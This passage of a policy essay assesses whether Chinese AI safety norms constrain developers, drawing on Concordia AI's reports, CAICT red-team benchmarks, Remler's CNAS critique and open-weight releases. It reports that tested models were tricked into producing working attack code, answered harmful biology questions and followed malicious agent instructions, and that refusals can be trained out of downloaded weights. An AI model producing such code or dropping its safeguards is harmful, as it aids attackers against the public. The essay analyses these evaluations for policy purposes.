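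In the detailed figures Concordia AI reported, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to trick them and resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time. All three developers had promised rigorous safety testing seven months before CAICT first released the results in July 2025. Some of the models may be older than the promise, but the results suggest the promise had not yet led to strong protection against this kind of misuse.

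CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, which removes much of the pressure on developers to fix problems. Companies probably take part because they can advertise a good score, and they lose no customers over a bad score that nobody can connect to a product. CAICT may still give developers their own results privately, and they may listen because it is a think tank under the industry ministry. One joint test by CAICT and Ant Group did name the model, and found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1. The testers called this a new type of "content security risk", which reflects the usual Chinese priority on content security.

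In February 2026 CAICT expanded the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, and added tests for agents. Concordia AI welcomed the change but noted that the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks. The first results, on agents that run on a user's own device, showed low rates of harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

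This is roughly what one would expect if binding rules worked better than pledges. Developers must pass a content check before launching a public chatbot, and their models do well on content. Refusing dangerous tasks depends much more on voluntary effort, and the models do worse at it. But developers have also had longer to work on filtering text, which is an easier technical problem than judging whether a series of actions is safe.

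### Three decisions in 2026

In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Z.ai had released the previous version, GLM-5.2, as an open model in June. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face incident* recounts how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after details of the attack triggered commercial models' guardrails. A model that helps defenders this readily may also help attackers, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find problems first.

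Z.ai has signed both the Seoul and the AIIA commitments, so a pledge could explain its caution. That explanation would be much stronger if Z.ai had tied each stage of the release to a published risk threshold, but nine months earlier the Future of Life Institute had found no quantitative safety plan at the company. Pressure from regulators is another possible explanation. ChinaTalk thought Beijing understood the cyber threat but did not yet see it as urgent, although the State Council had called in June for better rules on testing. Z.ai may also have had commercial reasons, since a staged release can give paying customers early access. The best guess is that Z.ai made its own judgement about the risk, perhaps with future rules in mind.

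ByteDance probably created its new AI data and safety department for commercial reasons. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a top-level unit under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming. The unit grew out of a data team founded in 2023, and the work that TechNode lists is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and evaluating data for ByteDance's models. ByteDance would need this work to compete even if it had no interest in safety. The law now requires ethics committees in some cases, but that requirement would not explain a new department. The department does look like a response to the AIIA commitments, whose first item is a dedicated safety team, but its name alone is weak evidence that a safety norm influenced ByteDance.

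The third decision concerns Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family. In late October, Concordia's newsletter reported curbs on Kimi's help with cyberattacks. A joint American and British evaluation had found the latest model, Kimi K3, roughly equal to the leading US models of about six months earlier, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Lawfare's commentators predicted that China would introduce cyber safety rules because hacking with Chinese models would eventually embarrass the Communist Party.

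If Moonshot made the same prediction, it had good reason to act early to avoid a stricter rule. It would also want to reassure business customers, who are unlikely to trust a company whose model is known for breaking into networks. Either motive seems a more plausible explanation than a general pledge to test models and study risks. Anticipating a regulator would still be a constraint, though from a rule the government had not yet written. How much the restrictions limit attackers is less certain, because K3 is an open-weight model, and a skilled user can download it and try to train them away.

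## Criticisms of the hopeful reading, and the replies

Brian Tse has put the hopeful case more strongly in the press than Concordia has in its reports. In August 2025 Time published his article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* Tse was responding to what he considered a common argument in US policy and technology circles, that China doesn't care about AI safety and so the United States would only fall behind by caring.

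Tse replied that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of going fast. He quoted Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, who said at Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before launch and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years, and its output of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year. If Tse is right about their motives, China's leaders will restrain developers for China's own sake, whatever other countries do.

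Only the assessments and the removals in this evidence directly concern what developers do. The removals are real enforcement, but a product can be non-compliant simply because nobody registered it, so the figure doesn't show that regulators were acting against frontier AI risks.

Concordia's own publications are more guarded. In its newsletter on the World AI Conference that summer, Concordia AI wrote that the implementation of China's global action plan "remains unclear" and that plans for an international AI organisation were still vague. Later in 2025 it noted that an official white paper on arms control covered AI and dual-use chemicals but left out AI's other weapons risks and cyber misuse. There was a similar contrast in May 2024, when the Carnegie Council introduced its interview with Tse and Ng by stating that AI safety was "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated".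 Five days later, Concordia's 2024 edition called companies' internal practices "largely a black box". Both statements can be true, but only the second is about whether norms constrain developers.

### Tools in reserve

A government can have a licensing system, a registry and the power to demand tests while developers do nothing about biological weapons or loss of control, because no official has asked them to. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes between having such powers and using them. It argues that the Chinese government already has the tools to make developers adopt frontier safety policies, and proposes that it do so. Such policies would also fit Xi's call for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But when the post appeared, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy, and DeepSeek had done no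 documented safety testing before releasing the weights of its V3.2 model.

The post criticises the companies, not Concordia. Concordia made the same distinction in 2023, when it concluded that China was not yet using its tools against frontier AI risks. The criticism does apply to Tse's article and to readers who cite Concordia's reports as proof of restraint.

China's habit of reusing its regulatory tools is a better defence. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, each adopting and refining the tools of earlier ones. The government first regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, then generative AI, and in the past two years has added labelling, psychological harm to users and job losses. This supports Ng's argument that officials could add biological weapons to the existing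 assessments.

The pattern makes it more likely that the norms will constrain developers in the future, but it isn't evidence that they do now. Officials have had the tools for over three years and have used them for many other purposes first. They also drop requirements that industry finds too hard to meet. Concordia AI reported that the final rules on AI companions left out provisions that companies would have struggled to apply at scale, but strengthened protections for children. Rules on frontier AI risks would be expensive for developers, so officials could easily cut them back in the same way.

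### Costs that outsiders miss

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also gives reasons to think foreigners underrate Chinese regulation. To pass the tests before launch, a model must answer at least 90% of the sensitive questions "correctly". Some companies waited several months for approval. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications.

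The companies that gave up are among the clearest examples of constraint, because the rule changed what they built. Sheehan doesn't name them or say how many there were, so it's hard to tell whether China lost any serious developers this way.

Much of the supervision is also private. Chinese internet regulators began meeting companies about their algorithms in 2022, and the two sides have met often since then to design tests and review the results. A developer might change a model after such a meeting without anyone announcing it. The lack of published penalties, for example under the ethics rules, is therefore weak evidence that officials are doing nothing.

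But it isn't evidence that they are doing something, either. Unseen meetings could be used to support almost any view of Chinese regulation. Sheehan also thinks regulators' growing experience has made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable", which suggests the burden on companies has fallen since 2023. His evidence refutes the view that Chinese AI rules are only for show, but it doesn't extend to frontier AI risks because, as he says, the 2023 rules were mainly meant to keep models within China's controls on information.

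### Safety for the party

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, used this point as a criticism in July 2025. It named Sheehan, his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the US company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." It didn't name Concordia, though Tse's article made a similar case a few weeks later.

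The argument is that Chinese companies may use the same safety terms as Western ones but mean different things by them. In the AIIA commitments, companies promised to red-team their models. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 also requires red-teaming, and defines it as testing a model against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The standard lists 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A foreign reader may therefore assume that a company is testing whether its model will help with a weapon, when it is checking the model's answers about Taiwan.

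China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. China Media Project argued that this kind of control is one of the catastrophic risks that safety researchers worry about, since AI could help authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion. If so, stricter enforcement could increase one serious risk without affecting the others.

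Concordia partly answers this criticism by using the label "safety/security" to warn readers when a Chinese text is ambiguous. Sheehan and Singer, two of the people China Media Project had criticised, gave a fuller reply that October in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). They found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control in a new standards roadmap, the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, cited different items from the same framework, "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety", and concluded that Chinese AI governance is an instrument of political control.

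Both sides describe the framework accurately, because it covers both kinds of risk. TC260's working group on AI safety is also mixed. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, wants to anticipate frontier risks, while Concordia AI says one of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

The party's desire for political control may even give it a reason to take some frontier AI risks seriously. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argues that a government obsessed with control has little incentive to let autonomous machines act unchecked. This is plausible for the risk of losing control of AI but much less so for misuse abroad, since a criminal in another country who attacks a hospital with a Chinese model doesn't threaten the party's rule.

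China Media Project is right about what officials enforce, and a model's caution about Taiwan is not evidence that its developer tested for dangerous capabilities. The criticism is less convincing about what worries officials, and it has weakened since 2025. But officials' newer worries appear mainly in frameworks and standards plans, which no authority can enforce with penalties.

### Capable models with weak safeguards

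If Chinese norms constrained developers on frontier AI risks, the effect should show in the most capable models they release. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report published in June, Remler (2026) found little sign of it. He criticizes the wider view that the United States should cooperate with Beijing on shared AI risks, and calls its supporters "willfully ignorant" of how the party uses AI safety as an instrument of power. He doesn't single out Concordia, and he uses its test scores as data.

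Remler reports that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as two leading American models. A US government evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He also found no Chinese technical paper on a model that mentioned testing for biological risks, although Chinese rules nominally require safeguards against them. (Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia had run such tests, but on other developers' finished models.)

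His most striking figures come from a benchmark of harmful questions about biology. Refusals fell sharply when developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Between successive releases, the share of questions refused fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's models. A developer with a firm rule against helping with biological weapons would surely have noticed the drop before launch.

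Remler says refusals recovered only after public benchmarks had exposed the problem. He takes this as a sign that developers add safeguards to improve their scores instead of building them in. The timing also suggests, but can't prove, that publicity changed what developers did when their pledges had not, which is a reason to support public testing, including Concordia's.

Part of the problem is that users can train the refusals out of a downloaded model, and Remler accepts that American open-weight models share this weakness. But the safeguards on Chinese models were often poor before anyone tampered with them. The Next Web reported an evaluation that put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, 2026).

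China had hardly any norm against such releases for developers to ignore. Registration covers services offered to the public in China, and model weights that foreigners download are not clearly such a service. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to welcome it, since open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win goodwill. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open models help China's chip industry and spread its technical standards to poorer countries. It says Beijing may introduce tiered rules for open models to balance these benefits against the security risks.

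On 30 September 2026, Concordia's Gabriel Wagner published *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?*, which considers how China weighs the risks of open models against their benefits. A month later, Concordia wrote in its newsletter that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open-weight releases. Treating this as a trade-off is reasonable, but it concedes much of Remler's point, because if the state is still deciding how much risk to accept, its norms have not yet settled what developers may release.

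Developers have become more careful since Remler wrote, though few releases have come with a safety report. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 that found safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. In November Tencent (2026) announced that it would publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks, along with the weights of its new Hy4 model. The Hy4 card ran to 81 pages and included outside evaluations of frontier AI risks, a first for a major Chinese company. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek had an outside assessor examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

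*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4, to reduce the risk of misuse in cyberattacks and harmful biological research. For an open model, this is a better safeguard than training it to refuse, because users can easily undo that training but would need suitable data and more work to teach the model what it never learned.

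These steps make Remler's harshest judgement, that Chinese developers had "done nothing" about biological risks, out of date for at least one company. But they don't show that a Chinese norm caused the change. Thorbecke attributes it to debates abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI. The prospect of this legislation could explain the new caution, but so could commercial motives, as with Moonshot's curbs on Kimi.

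### Concordia's own position

Concordia is also close to the people and organisations it describes. It has disclosed consulting fees from companies in the region, and its chief executive, Tse, belongs to the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which organised the AIIA commitments. When Concordia wrote in its newsletter that a request for progress reports on those commitments was a sign of serious intent, it was judging a programme run by a body that Tse advises. GovAI also lists Tse as an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology.

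Concordia has even closer ties to Shanghai AI Lab, with which it co-wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, took part in Concordia's forum at the World AI Conference in 2026. Zhou also chairs TC260's working group, so the head of Concordia's research partner leads the AI safety work of a standards body that Concordia covers.

Concordia has foreign relationships to protect as well. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco that October, and that Google DeepMind had joined discussions Concordia hosted. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. An organisation that brings the two sides together has a reason to present each as willing to cooperate, and an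 overly hopeful answer to the Americans' question could do harm.

Any bias in Concordia's reports is more likely to be in emphasis than in false claims. It could affect which developments Concordia welcomes in its newsletter and which awkward questions it leaves to others. For instance, a group based in Beijing would probably find it hard to campaign against political censorship in safety tests.

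In Concordia's defence, its roles are public, and the same contacts give it access that few foreign researchers have. It also publishes much of its evidence, including a companion website for the 2026 edition and risk scores for named developers' models, many of them unflattering to Chinese companies. Remler has no sympathy for its hopes of cooperation but relied on its cyber scores to compare Chinese and American models. The AI Frontiers commentary called Concordia's work with Shanghai AI Lab a significant step forward for Chinese risk testing, though it judged China's safety work far less mature than America's.

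Readers can check Concordia's summaries of rules against the originals, and its test scores against other evaluations. They should be more careful with its opinions on how serious an institution is, especially one that Concordia works with. Its ties would matter most if it described what happens inside companies, where outsiders can check very little, but it has mostly declined to do so.
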